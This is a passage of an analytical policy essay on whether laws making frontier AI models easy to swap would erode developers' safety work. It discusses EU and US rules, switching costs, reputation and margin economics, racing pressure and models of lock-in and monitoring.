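# Would making frontier AI models interchangeable intensify competition at the expense of safety?

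## What interchangeable models are and which rules would bring them about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models at great expense and sell access to them, charging mostly by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Other firms build products on these models. Some laws already make it easier for those firms to replace one company's model with another's, and more are under discussion. Supporters of such rules want the lower prices and better service that competition usually brings. Critics worry that frontier models can harm people who never bought them, and that preventing such harm depends on money from customers who stay.

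A mid-sized retailer might use an AI agent to answer its shoppers. The agent reads a message, looks up the order, decides whether to grant a refund and writes the reply. The retailer wants to switch the agent to another developer's model, perhaps because the new one is cheaper or because the current developer has just had a security incident. If switching takes an afternoon, the retailer can easily leave a careless developer or move to a cheaper one, and the effect on safety depends heavily on which it does more often. If switching takes nine months, the current developer can count on the retailer's money for a while whatever it does, and may spend some of it on testing its next model. People who worry about AI safety disagree about which situation is better.

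### What the retailer would have to replace

The easy part is the programming interface (API), the set of commands through which the retailer's software sends text to the model and receives an answer. Developers' interfaces differ in details, such as how to mark an instruction or how the model calls a tool, but a programmer can write a translation layer in days, and free software for this exists. Google and Anthropic also accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, though Anthropic offers this mainly so that people can try its models.

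Prompts, the written instructions that tell the agent how to behave, are harder to move to a new model than they look. The retailer's staff have adjusted them, sentence by sentence, to the habits of one model. A line that stops the old model from promising refunds too freely may make the new one refuse refunds it should grant. The retailer can copy the text in a second, but it needs tests to find out whether the prompts still work, ideally a few hundred past conversations with an agreed right answer for each. A retailer that has such a collection can rerun it overnight. Without one, it will discover problems only when its shoppers run into them. For many firms, reworking and testing prompts is probably the largest cost of moving, though no supplier bills them for it.

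The retailer may also have fine-tuned its model, which means training it further on the retailer's own examples to change its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. If the model is closed, the changed parameters stay on the developer's servers, and they would not work in a different model anyway because they adjust one particular network. The retailer can keep its examples and pay to fine-tune a new model on them. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the retailer can move the tuned model to a new hosting company without changing its behavior.

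The agent also needs access to the order database, the payment system and the parcel tracker. Each connection includes a description that the model reads to work out when and how to use the tool. Models vary in how reliably they do this, so even a technically compatible connection must be tested again with a new model.

The last things to move are stored memory and chat history. Chat transcripts are plain text, which any model can read. But many systems store memory as embeddings, lists of numbers that encode the meaning of a passage so that software can search for it. Embeddings from one model don't work with another, so the retailer may have to recompute them from the original text. An individual who uses a chat assistant has no tests or order database, so a few years of accumulated memory may be almost the only thing that discourages them from switching.

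Economists use "switching cost" to mean the total money, time and quality that a customer loses by changing provider. A customer is locked in when this cost keeps them with a provider they would otherwise leave. Suppose moving would cost the retailer $60,000 and it plans two years ahead. It will move only if the new model saves more than $60,000 over 24 months, or $2,500 a month. The current developer can therefore charge up to $2,500 a month more than an equally good rival and keep the account. In general, the maximum premium is S/T, where S is the switching cost and T is the number of months over which the customer counts the savings. A rule that halved the switching cost would halve the maximum premium.

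That premium adds to the developer's margin, the part of the price left after the cost of serving the customer. The developer can spend the margin on research or safety work, or keep it as profit, and the size of the margin doesn't determine which. The premium isn't always a net gain, because developers may give part of it away in advance, as free credits, to win customers they expect to keep.

Easy switching is also different from commoditization, in which products become so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. Newspapers, for example, are easy to switch between but have always differed. If models remain different, customers who can switch freely may choose the best one instead of the cheapest.

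### Interfaces, data and quality

Discussions of "interoperable AI" tend to conflate several things. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, the connection of systems and services, from regulatory interoperability, the deliberate overlap of rules between countries. Only the technical kind matters here, and it needs to be divided further.

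Two models have matching interfaces if the same software can use both. Data is portable if the customer can take records, settings or history to another provider in usable form. For the retailer's purposes, two models are of equal quality if they handle refunds about equally well. A retailer could have fully portable data and identical interfaces and still find that the new model gets one refund in twenty wrong, while the old one got one in fifty wrong.

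Legislators can require matching interfaces and movable data. An interoperability mandate is a legal duty to let a product work with rivals' products through shared or open interfaces, and such mandates are common in telecoms and banking. Legislators cannot make one company's model as good as another's without forcing the leader to hand over its parameters, and none of the rules described below comes close to requiring that. Models become similar in quality when developers catch up with one another or when somebody releases a strong open-weight model.

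Models are interchangeable when customers can replace one with another with little effort or expense and without losing much by switching. A mandate can reduce some of the effort and expense, but it has much less effect on what customers lose by using a different model. The benefits and harms that people expect from mandates are therefore limited by how alike the models already are.

### Whom safety work protects

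Safety work covers research, testing, safeguards and monitoring meant to prevent harm from a model, including harm to people who are not customers. The retailer wants some of this work for its own benefit. It would pay something to avoid an agent that invents a returns policy or tells one shopper another's address, and it will notice such failures fairly soon.

Other safety work does little for the retailer. A developer may spend months making sure its model will not help a stranger break into a hospital's computers or produce a pathogen, or testing whether the model would deceive its overseers. If that work fails, the victims are mostly people who had no part in the sale. Economists call such harm an externality. The retailer might even find the work a nuisance, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some harmless ones and can slow every reply.

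The boundary is sometimes unclear. Defenses against shoppers who try to trick the agent into leaking data protect both the retailer and its other shoppers, and a firm may not want to be associated with a notorious supplier. But customers who switch can reward only what they notice and care about. Anyone who claims that switching makes models safer has to specify which kind of safety they mean.

### The EU Data Act

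The closest thing to a general interoperability mandate for AI models is the EU's Data Act (available on EUR-Lex), whose drafters had cloud computing in mind. Its chapter on switching has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers providers of "data processing services" to customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. According to the preamble, legislators made the rules mandatory because the industry's own codes of conduct had seen limited uptake and open standards and interfaces were generally unavailable.

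A customer who wants to leave has to give at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 calendar days to complete the switch while keeping the service running. It can extend this to at most seven months only if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend the period once for any reason. Afterwards, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve data. Customers on free credits have the same rights, which matters for start-ups that a cloud company has offered credits to win their business.

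Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching, but no more than the switch costs them. From that date they may not charge for switching, though two other kinds of payment are still allowed. They may charge a customer who uses two providers side by side for data transfer, at cost, and, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* points out, they may write proportionate early-termination penalties into their contracts. The ban saves the retailer little. Transfer fees are a burden for firms with enormous archives, but a few years of refund conversations is a small amount of text. A termination penalty on a discounted three-year contract could cost the retailer much more.

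Two definitions determine what the retailer may take with it. "Exportable data" means the input and output data, including metadata, generated by its use of the service, except anything protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. "Digital assets" are things such as applications and configuration settings that the customer has a right to use independently of the contract. The transcripts, prompts and fine-tuning examples are all portable on a natural reading, but the fine-tuned parameters almost certainly are not.

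The Act also contains a concept close to equal quality. "Functional equivalence" means restoring a minimum level of functionality at the new provider, so that the new service delivers "a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" for features that both services share. That would be a remarkable demand if applied to language models. But only providers of bare infrastructure, such as servers and networks, have to help achieve it, and even they need take only reasonable measures and don't have to rebuild the customer's service at the new provider. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) confirms that sellers of software and platforms have lighter duties. They must offer open interfaces free of charge, export data in a common machine-readable format, and comply with interoperability standards once the Commission has listed them in an official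 repository.

That last duty, compliance with listed standards, could one day matter more than the others. The Act calls for such standards to cover "behavioural interoperability" as well as data formats. Someone could try to write one for models, but it would have to define what it means for two models to behave alike, which researchers struggle to do even for successive versions of the same model. The Act also exempts providers from having to develop new technology or disclose trade secrets to make switching work.

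All this assumes that the chapter covers AI models, which the Act does not mention as a covered service. The lawyer Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that it often does. The Act defines covered services by how they work. They must give on-demand access over a network to a shared, configurable and elastic pool of computing resources, with minimal effort by the provider. A business that buys model access by the token (a fragment of a word) signs up by itself and uses as much as it likes. On Gauci's account, it is in substance buying computing power. The case is stronger for models that a cloud company hosts, such as those on Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, because the underlying cloud already falls under the Act.

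Consumer chat services probably fall outside the definition of a data processing service. The Commission does not treat listening to music through an online service as using a data processing service, and Gauci thinks an ordinary chatbot user resembles the listener because the user wants answers rather than computing resources. Business versions in which administrators manage workspaces and deploy tuned models come closer to meeting the definition.

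The argument is plausible, but it is not settled law. An opponent would say that the retailer, too, wants answers, and that choosing a model from a menu is hardly configuring computing resources. The Commission's guidance does not bind courts, and Gauci expects the outcome to depend on how broadly the EU's Court of Justice reads "configurable" and "elastic". Gauci also holds that the Act gives no way to obtain training data, model weights or "model outputs as such". This seems right about weights but needs qualifying for outputs, because the switching chapter expressly counts output data from the customer's own use as exportable.

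Even if Gauci is right about scope, the chapter would change less for model customers than for cloud customers. Frontier developers already document their interfaces, since nobody could buy from them otherwise. The rules would matter more for what accumulates on a developer's platform over time, such as saved agents, logs and memory. They would not affect the retailer's biggest expense, which is testing whether the new model does the job.

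The chapter may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the EU's data laws. It includes exemptions for contracts dated 12 September 2025 or earlier if the service is largely adapted to one customer or comes from a smaller provider. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that the exemption for smaller providers does not cover infrastructure. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), two committees of the European Parliament want to remove both exemptions, partly because they fear providers would relabel standard products as custom-made. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The outcome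 probably matters little for frontier models, because the largest developers are not small firms, they sell standard products, and many of their customers signed up after the cut-off date.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's other relevant law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), applies to different companies. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, and only for services on a fixed list, such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, the seven gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

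The same review left the law unchanged, so generative AI does not join the list of services (Kirkwood, 2026, *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*). Respondents to the Commission's consultation had disagreed about whether to add it. Some thought strict enforcement of existing duties would be enough, because gatekeepers build AI into services that the law already covers. Others wanted generative AI listed by name, and a smaller group thought it was too early for any regulation.

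The law could still cover some AI services. Its list already includes "virtual assistants", and although the Commission has never designated anyone in that category, it is now considering whether some AI services belong there. In November 2025 it also opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers. Kirkwood reported that decisions on these were due by November 2026, and that a wider inquiry into whether the law's duties suit cloud services would run until May 2027. Britain has a parallel regime that lets its competition authority set tailored rules for individual firms. The authority has designated Google and Apple and, as Pinsent Masons' *DMA focus switches to AI and cloud computing* describes, has begun to examine Microsoft's business software.

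Still, the European Commission's *DMA Review* lists five concerns about AI, and moving a business from one model to another is not among them. The five are equal access to operating systems, gatekeepers that favor their own AI, access to data, dependence on cloud companies, and cooperation between regulators.

The most concrete result so far is the European Commission's binding decision of 16 July 2026 on how Google must open Android to rival AI services. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that other assistants will be able to use on equal terms with Google's Gemini, including waking the assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen, acting inside other apps and running models on the device. Google must supply nearly all of this free of charge by 1 August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at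 once.

For five sensitive features, including the automation of tasks inside apps, Google may admit only services that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Independent bodies take part in the certification. A mandate can evidently carry conditions, but how well they work is less clear. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that the scheme gives Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's draft had taken away.

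The same analysis classifies the decision as vertical interoperability, which connects a product to the layer beneath it, in this case an assistant to an operating system. The decision makes it easier for the roughly 60% of European mobile users who have Android devices to switch assistants. It doesn't help the retailer, whose agent runs on a server, or transfer a user's memories from Gemini to a rival.

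A companion decision issued the same day goes a little further. From January 2027, Google must share anonymized search data with competitors at a price set by formula, and the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) states that chatbots with search functions qualify. This is about as close as current law comes to addressing the quality of rival services. It gives competitors data that only Google can gather at scale, but leaves them to build their own services with it.

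### Federal buyers and voluntary protocols

The United States has no counterpart to the Data Act's switching chapter, but its federal government is a very large customer. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. The memorandum directs agencies to guard against lock-in by including terms in their tenders and contracts on matters such as knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and transparent pricing.

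Such a rule binds vendors only when they sell to the government, and it leaves the details to each contract. A developer is unlikely to hand its frontier model to an agency that is about to leave, so "model portability" may in practice cover little more than tuning data and test results, unless the model is open-weight. The indirect effect could be larger, because a company that builds an export function for a buyer as large as the government has little reason to withhold it from other customers. This is a guess based on how software firms usually behave, not on data about this memorandum.

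Some of the work needs no law. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The maker of a tool writes one small program, called a server, that lists what the tool can do and accepts requests in a standard form. Any application that supports the protocol can read the list and pass it to whichever model it uses. The retailer would write its order-lookup server once and keep it whenever it changed models. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects.

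This is a better record than that of the cloud industry's codes of conduct, because every developer gains when more tools work with its model. Developers gain much less from helping customers move their stored memories and tuned models to a competitor, and no comparable protocol has spread for those. If mandates add anything to what the market does by itself, they will probably do so by making memories and tuned models easier to move. Some campaigners would go further and require developers to serve all customers on neutral terms.

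The law in force in December 2026 makes models somewhat easier to replace, mostly in peripheral ways. The dispute is about whether to go further, and there are three main positions. The first is that interchangeable models would shrink the profit margins that pay for safety work and drive developers to race, meaning they would build and release models faster than they would if they could bind one another to a common pace. The second is that customers who can leave easily will discipline careless developers, whom lock-in protects. The third is that market structure matters less than whether there is a safety floor, a minimum safety requirement that binds every competitor however easily its customers can leave.

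## The case that interchangeability would weaken safety

The argument that interchangeable models would weaken safety has five premises:

1. An interoperability mandate lowers customers' switching costs.
2. Lower switching costs cut developers' margins.
3. Developers with thinner margins do less safety work.
4. Sharper rivalry also shortens the time that developers spend on testing before a release.
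5. The resulting loss of safety falls mostly on people who are not customers.

No single author defends all five links in the chain, so critics of mandates have to combine arguments from several sources. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) comes closest to defending them all. Kannegieter expects commoditization to force developers to cut prices as far as they can, and to weaken the teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere that guard against misuse. But the essay is about models that become similar because rivals catch up, and the teams lose influence for a reason that has little to do with budgets. A developer's safeguards apply only to people who use its models, so they achieve less once someone else offers an equally good model without them.

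Hardly anyone disputes that portability rules would lower switching costs somewhat, or that the worst harms from AI models would reach people who neither buy nor sell them. People disagree about how far developers' profit margins would fall, whether safety work depends on those margins, and whether easier switching would shorten testing at all.

### From switching costs to margins

How much a mandate could save a customer depends on what the customer has bought. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur say they think changing models already costs very little, partly because routing software can send the same request to whichever developer the customer picks. That probably understates the retesting a business like the retailer faces. They expect lock-in to grow instead in what surrounds the model, namely stored memory, document collections, custom workflows and eventually "digital workers" that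 learn a company's unwritten knowledge.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts current switching costs higher. It lists chat history, coding agents wired into a firm's software pipeline, and the credentials attached to tool connections as sources of those costs. It also cites an estimate that moving usage to open-weight models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. Users who forgo that saving are paying for reliability and integration as well as avoiding the trouble of switching. A portability rule could reduce only the trouble of switching, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the $25 billion is due to it.

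Narayanan and Kapur use a textbook model, Bertrand competition, to argue that lower switching costs would shrink margins. When two firms sell the same thing and customers can move freely, each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. That leaves nothing to pay for training the next model, let alone for safety research. They think selling model access fits this description unusually well, because at least three developers offer similar performance at similar cost and public benchmarks make the similarity easy to see. The industry may invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. They calculate that to earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5%, it would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year.

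Some businesspeople share the worry. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The article describes Anthropic as particularly exposed because it is strongest with business customers, who pay more than consumers. The EU's Data Act would help these same customers, if it covers model access at all. Still, Rogers was giving an opinion, not measuring margins.

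The effect on margins will be smaller if models remain different, or if developers already return much of the lock-in premium to customers as free credits. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to escape thin margins by selling products that customers find hard to leave, and they want interoperability and portability rules in place before that happens. They draw no conclusion about safety, but someone who accepted the rest of the argument would expect such rules to keep safety budgets small.

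### Why a careful seller needs a margin

Economists have a theory of how profit margins affect the care sellers take with goods whose quality buyers cannot inspect before paying. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest if no court enforces its promises and its managers place no value on honesty. They assumed that if a seller cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next purchase and none comes back.

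Even that is not enough when the price only just covers costs. A seller that earns nothing on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cuts quality, keeps the saving and leaves the market. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, which drives out careful sellers. A seller stays careful only if the future margins it would lose are worth more than the saving from cutting corners. Shapiro (1983) reached the same result in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. High-quality goods sell above cost, which discourages sellers from lowering quality and repays them for building a reputation.

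Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 a year and spends 8 of it on safety work, which we can call care. Its customers would leave if they knew it had stopped this work. After all expenses, it keeps a margin of *m* a year. It values next year's money at 0.8 of this year's. If it keeps spending on care, it earns *m* every year, which is worth *m* × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 5*m*.

If the developer cuts corners, it earns *m* + 8 a year until its customers find out, and nothing after that. If they find out after one year, cutting corners earns *m* + 8. Staying careful is the better choice if 5*m* is at least *m* + 8, so the margin must be at least 2. If they take three years to find out, the developer earns *m* + 8 three times, which is worth 2.44 × (*m* + 8) in today's money. Then 5*m* must be at least 2.44*m* + 19.52, so the margin must be at least about 7.6.

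In general, the margin must be at least 8 × (1.25ⁿ − 1), where *n* is the number of years until discovery and 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8. This follows from the formula in the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), in which slow detection has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Shapiro gives "safety features" as the example of an attribute that buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

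The formula also implies that a safety floor would reduce the margin needed to keep a developer careful. If the law already requires 5 of the 8, the developer can save only 3 by cutting corners.

| Years until customers find out | Margin needed if all 8 of care is voluntary | Margin needed if the law compels 5 of the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 6.2 |

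Suppose an interchangeability mandate cuts a developer's margin from 9 to 5 and sets no minimum safety standard. The developer still has every reason to keep a retailer's agent from inventing refund policies, because the retailer would notice within weeks. But a margin of 5 may be too small to deter a kind of carelessness that takes three years to come to light, even if a margin of 9 was enough. Thinner margins therefore first threaten the safety work whose neglect is slow to detect. That probably includes defenses against rare, severe misuse, which can look sound until somebody gets through.

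The numbers depend heavily on how patient the developer is. If it valued next year's money at 0.95 of this year's, a margin of 1.3 would be enough even if discovery took three years. A company that fears it may not survive the next two years is less patient than that, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that AI start-ups feel such pressure despite their high valuations.

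The margin also includes more than ordinary profit, because Klein and Leffler count all income above the costs that a firm could recover by closing down. A developer cannot recover the cost of a finished training run this way, so it stands to lose even the income that merely repays that cost. A frontier developer could be losing money overall and still have good reason to protect its customers' trust.

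### Problems with the step from margins to safety work

In Klein and Leffler's model, as in Shapiro's, buyers can switch sellers freely. They willingly pay a premium because they distrust a seller whose price is too low to give it a reason to stay honest. On this theory, careful sellers don't need lock-in, and easy switching alone would not eliminate their margins. But buyers have to be able to recognize a suspiciously low price. The retailer knows almost nothing about what a frontier model costs to build and test, and may choose the cheaper model.

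Lock-in can work against the mechanism. In the worked example, suppose customers find out after one year but only half of them can leave, and the developer then goes back to being careful. The margin needed to keep it careful from the start doubles, from 2 to 4. If nobody can leave, no margin is large enough. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes a similar effect in its model of vendors and the businesses that deploy their AI. A business that can show evidence of harm recovers a fraction δ of its exposure, and lock-in reduces that fraction to δ/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the switching cost. At *s* = 1 the business recovers half as much. The model assumes this effect and does not establish it, but the assumption is reasonable, and it leaves the premise that margins support safety open to real dispute.

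The gap is wider for safety work that protects outsiders. Customers who don't notice or mind its absence won't leave over it, so the managers in Klein and Leffler's model, who care only about wealth, would drop it however high their profit margin. For that work, the premise depends on developers who want to do it for its own sake and need money to pay for it. Some developers may well fit that description, but this is a claim about the people in charge, and the theory of quality premiums doesn't support it.

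Investors can supply the money instead of customers. By Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. A defender of the premise can answer that investors provide such sums only because they expect high margins later. A mandate that made those margins look unlikely could therefore shrink safety budgets years before it changed any prices.

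*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several firms competing for the same customers. Competition generally drives these firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because others receive part of the value of a safer model. This gives critics of mandates some support if easier switching would reduce the supplier's share further, which seems likely but is an inference from the paper's analysis. In that analysis, the competition that raises safety is among the supplier's customers, and frontier developers competing with one another may behave differently.

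### Competition and time for testing

Rivalry could also weaken safety even if no company's budget shrank, because each week of testing would mean more lost sales. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives an early account of how this would work. One company speeds up by spending less on safety, security and assessing its product's effects. Its rivals then expect to finish lower in the race, so they cut back too. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile.

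*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) applies the same reasoning to developers' tests of whether an AI model could, for instance, help make a weapon. In the paper's theoretical model, commercial pressure pushes developers to keep these tests short and predictable. Unless outside evaluators step in, investment in new tests for unfamiliar dangers falls quickly, and developers notice later that an AI model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The paper calls the evidence that this happens in the actual AI market tentative.

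The best-known statements about competition and AI safety come from two large surveys of the research, with expert advisers nominated by some 30 countries. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), notes that training a leading model is very expensive (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4, a 2023 model), while answering one more question costs a few cents. A developer that gets ahead can serve a huge market cheaply and leave the runner-up with little. Developers are therefore strongly tempted to skip some tests if doing so could win them the lead.

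The report adds that fierce competition tends to make firms underinvest in safety in markets with high fixed costs, low costs per customer and strong network effects, where a product gains value as more people use it. It cites theory and studies of other industries, such as early commercial aviation, but acknowledges that, as of January 2025, "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". Tsoy's paper is also theoretical, so it doesn't supply that direct evidence.

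Critics of mandates tend to leave out two points found in the same pages. Releasing a risky model can damage a company's reputation, and over the long run this may outweigh the short-term pressure to hurry. Market power also has dangers. If hospitals and banks depend on one developer, governments may feel obliged to rescue it, and a company that expects a rescue may take greater risks. Evidence from other industries on whether rescued firms take greater risks is mixed.

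In the second edition, a year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed competition under "market failures". They warn that a developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work over time is limited. The report is carefully worded throughout, stating that companies "may face" trade-offs between speed and risk reduction.

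The passages on competition in both editions discuss rivalry in general. They don't make the comparison this premise needs, between a market in which customers can leave easily and one in which they can't. Easy switching could raise or lower the pressure to race. If any customer can move to a better model at once, a developer loses more by being second. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* counts the chance to lock customers in among the rewards for finishing first, and a mandate would shrink that reward. Judging which effect is larger calls for formal models of racing.

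### Harm to outsiders and firms with little to lose

The least controversial part of the argument is that much of the potential harm falls on outsiders. Bengio's 2025 report compares this harm to pollution, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of people whose faces appear in fake intimate images that somebody else made with AI. Developers also acknowledge it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share sale filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

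Researchers' opinions are consistent with this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority than it had. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples also included everyday failures, such as biased decisions. They may think the neglected work is mainly the kind that guards against rare disasters, although an opinion survey doesn't measure what companies spend.

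*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a security-policy think tank in Washington, expects businesses and government agencies to be more wary of risk than consumers are. It also calls corner-cutting under competition "only one channel" through which commerce affects security, and does not claim that one market structure is safer than another.

The usual legal remedy for harm to outsiders is to make the company pay for it, but a company cannot pay more than it has. As Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of damage exactly like one that causes $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, and then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, an injurer who must pay for any harm it causes takes no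 care if its assets are small enough. Above that level, it takes more care the more assets it has.

The reasoning might apply to AI as follows. Suppose a $50 million safeguard lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a thousand, making it worth $1 billion to society. A developer with $130 billion to lose would value the safeguard at $130 million and buy it, while one with $20 billion to lose would value it at $20 million and decline. Much of a company's value comes from the margins it expects to earn, so a mandate that cut those margins could leave the first developer with as little to lose as the second. This last step extends the model, since Shavell did not write about margins or switching. Even the richer developer counts only 13% of the harm, and would refuse the same safeguard if it cost $200 million.

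The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. Being careful may then be cheaper for a company even if its assets are well below the harm it could cause. But courts would have to decide what proper care means for a frontier model and trace a harm back to a design choice, when the developer, the firm that built the product, the business that deployed it and the person who used it may all share responsibility. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can do this. While that remains uncertain, developers have less to fear from the courts whatever their margins are, and a mandate would remove less deterrence.

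## The case that easier switching disciplines providers

Suppose the retailer's agent starts telling shoppers one another's addresses. If the retailer can leave easily, the developer has to fix the fault quickly or lose the account. If the retailer is locked in, it can complain, but the developer knows the retailer will probably keep paying. The retailer knows this too, so it has less reason to spend money looking for faults. Supporters of easier switching therefore conclude that lock-in makes models less safe.

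Proponents of easier switching can accept the quality-premium theory, in which a developer needs a profit margin worth protecting to stay careful, and still argue that the margin deters carelessness only if customers can take it away by leaving.

### How lock-in reduces monitoring

Burnat and Davidson model part of this argument mathematically in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, a vendor sells an AI system to a business, and a regulator can fine the vendor if there is evidence that the system caused harm.

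The vendor first chooses how much to spend on mitigation, which makes harm less likely, and how far to open its system to inspection. The business sees both choices, then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. If harm then occurs, openness and close monitoring both make it more likely that somebody can prove what went wrong.

The business monitors only as long as it expects to recover more than it spends on monitoring. Under the earlier formula for what it can recover with proof, δ/(1 + *s*), a business with a switching cost *s* of 9 recovers only a tenth as much as one that can leave for free. A higher switching cost therefore leads to less monitoring and less evidence, so the vendor expects fewer fines and spends less on mitigation.

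The vendor also makes its system only as transparent as buyers formally require, because anything more would help the regulator build a case. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance". The vendor meets the formal requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and mitigation is subtracted directly from that figure.

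| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 9, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| *s* = 1, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| *s* = 1, independent audits | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

In Burnat and Davidson's example, which uses illustrative numbers not fitted to data, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 more than triples the business's monitoring and lowers expected harm by about 27%. If independent audits also expose the vendor to fines whatever the business does, the vendor eliminates the harm, and the business stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find.

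Most of the reduction in harm in the last row comes from the audits. An appendix shows that less than half as much audit exposure would end the harm at any level of lock-in. Portability alone would not end it, since solving the same equations gives an expected harm of 0.21 for a business that can leave for free, compared with 0.42 for one that can never leave. Burnat and Davidson warn, though, that audits can become a formality if the auditors lack real access or independence.

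The business in this model monitors only because some of the harm falls on it. If it bore a tenth as much of the harm, the same cut in switching cost would lower expected harm by only about 5%, from 0.41 to 0.39. If it bore none, it wouldn't monitor at all, and the switching cost would make no difference. The model therefore offers some support for portability as a remedy for an agent that leaks addresses, but almost none for an AI model that helps a stranger make a pathogen.

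The model has only one vendor, so no customer leaves, and the discipline comes from fines. The vendor's benefit from a sale is fixed, so easier switching never lowers its revenue. The model therefore can't capture the squeeze on margins that critics of mandates expect. A smaller benefit wouldn't change mitigation unless it was so small that the vendor preferred not to sell.

### Margins and departures in one formula

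A simple formula can combine the two sides. Take the developer from the earlier example, with revenue of 100 a year, and suppose it considers skipping a safeguard for one year. It would save the cost of the safeguard. A year later its customers would find out, and some of them would leave for good, taking their margin with them. If the developer values next year's money at 0.8 of this year's, a loss of 1 a year starting next year is worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or 4, today. So:

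deterrent = 4 × margin × share of customers who leave

The developer keeps the safeguard if the deterrent is at least as large as the safeguard's cost. When every customer leaves, the formula gives the quality-premium theory's basic case, in which care costs 8 and a margin of 2 is just enough.

| Market | Margin | Share who leave | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lock-in | 40 | 10% | 16 |
| Easy switching, margin falls to a quarter | 10 | 60% | 24 |
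| Easy switching, margin falls to an eighth | 5 | 60% | 12 |

The developer would keep a safeguard that costs 20 a year only in the second market, and one that costs 14 in the first and second but not the third. A mandate that moved the developer from the first market to the second would therefore make it more careful, because departures rise sixfold while the margin falls only to a quarter of its earlier level, but a mandate that moved it to the third would make it less careful.

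A mandate strengthens the deterrent only if the share of customers who leave rises proportionally more than margins fall. If margins fall by a quarter, that share has to rise by more than a third, for instance from 10% to 14%. This is harder where switching is already easy. If 60% of customers would already leave, the share can rise only to 100%, so cutting margins by more than 40% must weaken the deterrent. Mandates are therefore most promising where customers find it very hard to switch.

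Nobody has measured either effect for a mandate on AI models, and we would need evidence about customers' behavior to know whether they actually leave over safety. The formula also makes several simplifications, some of which matter a lot.

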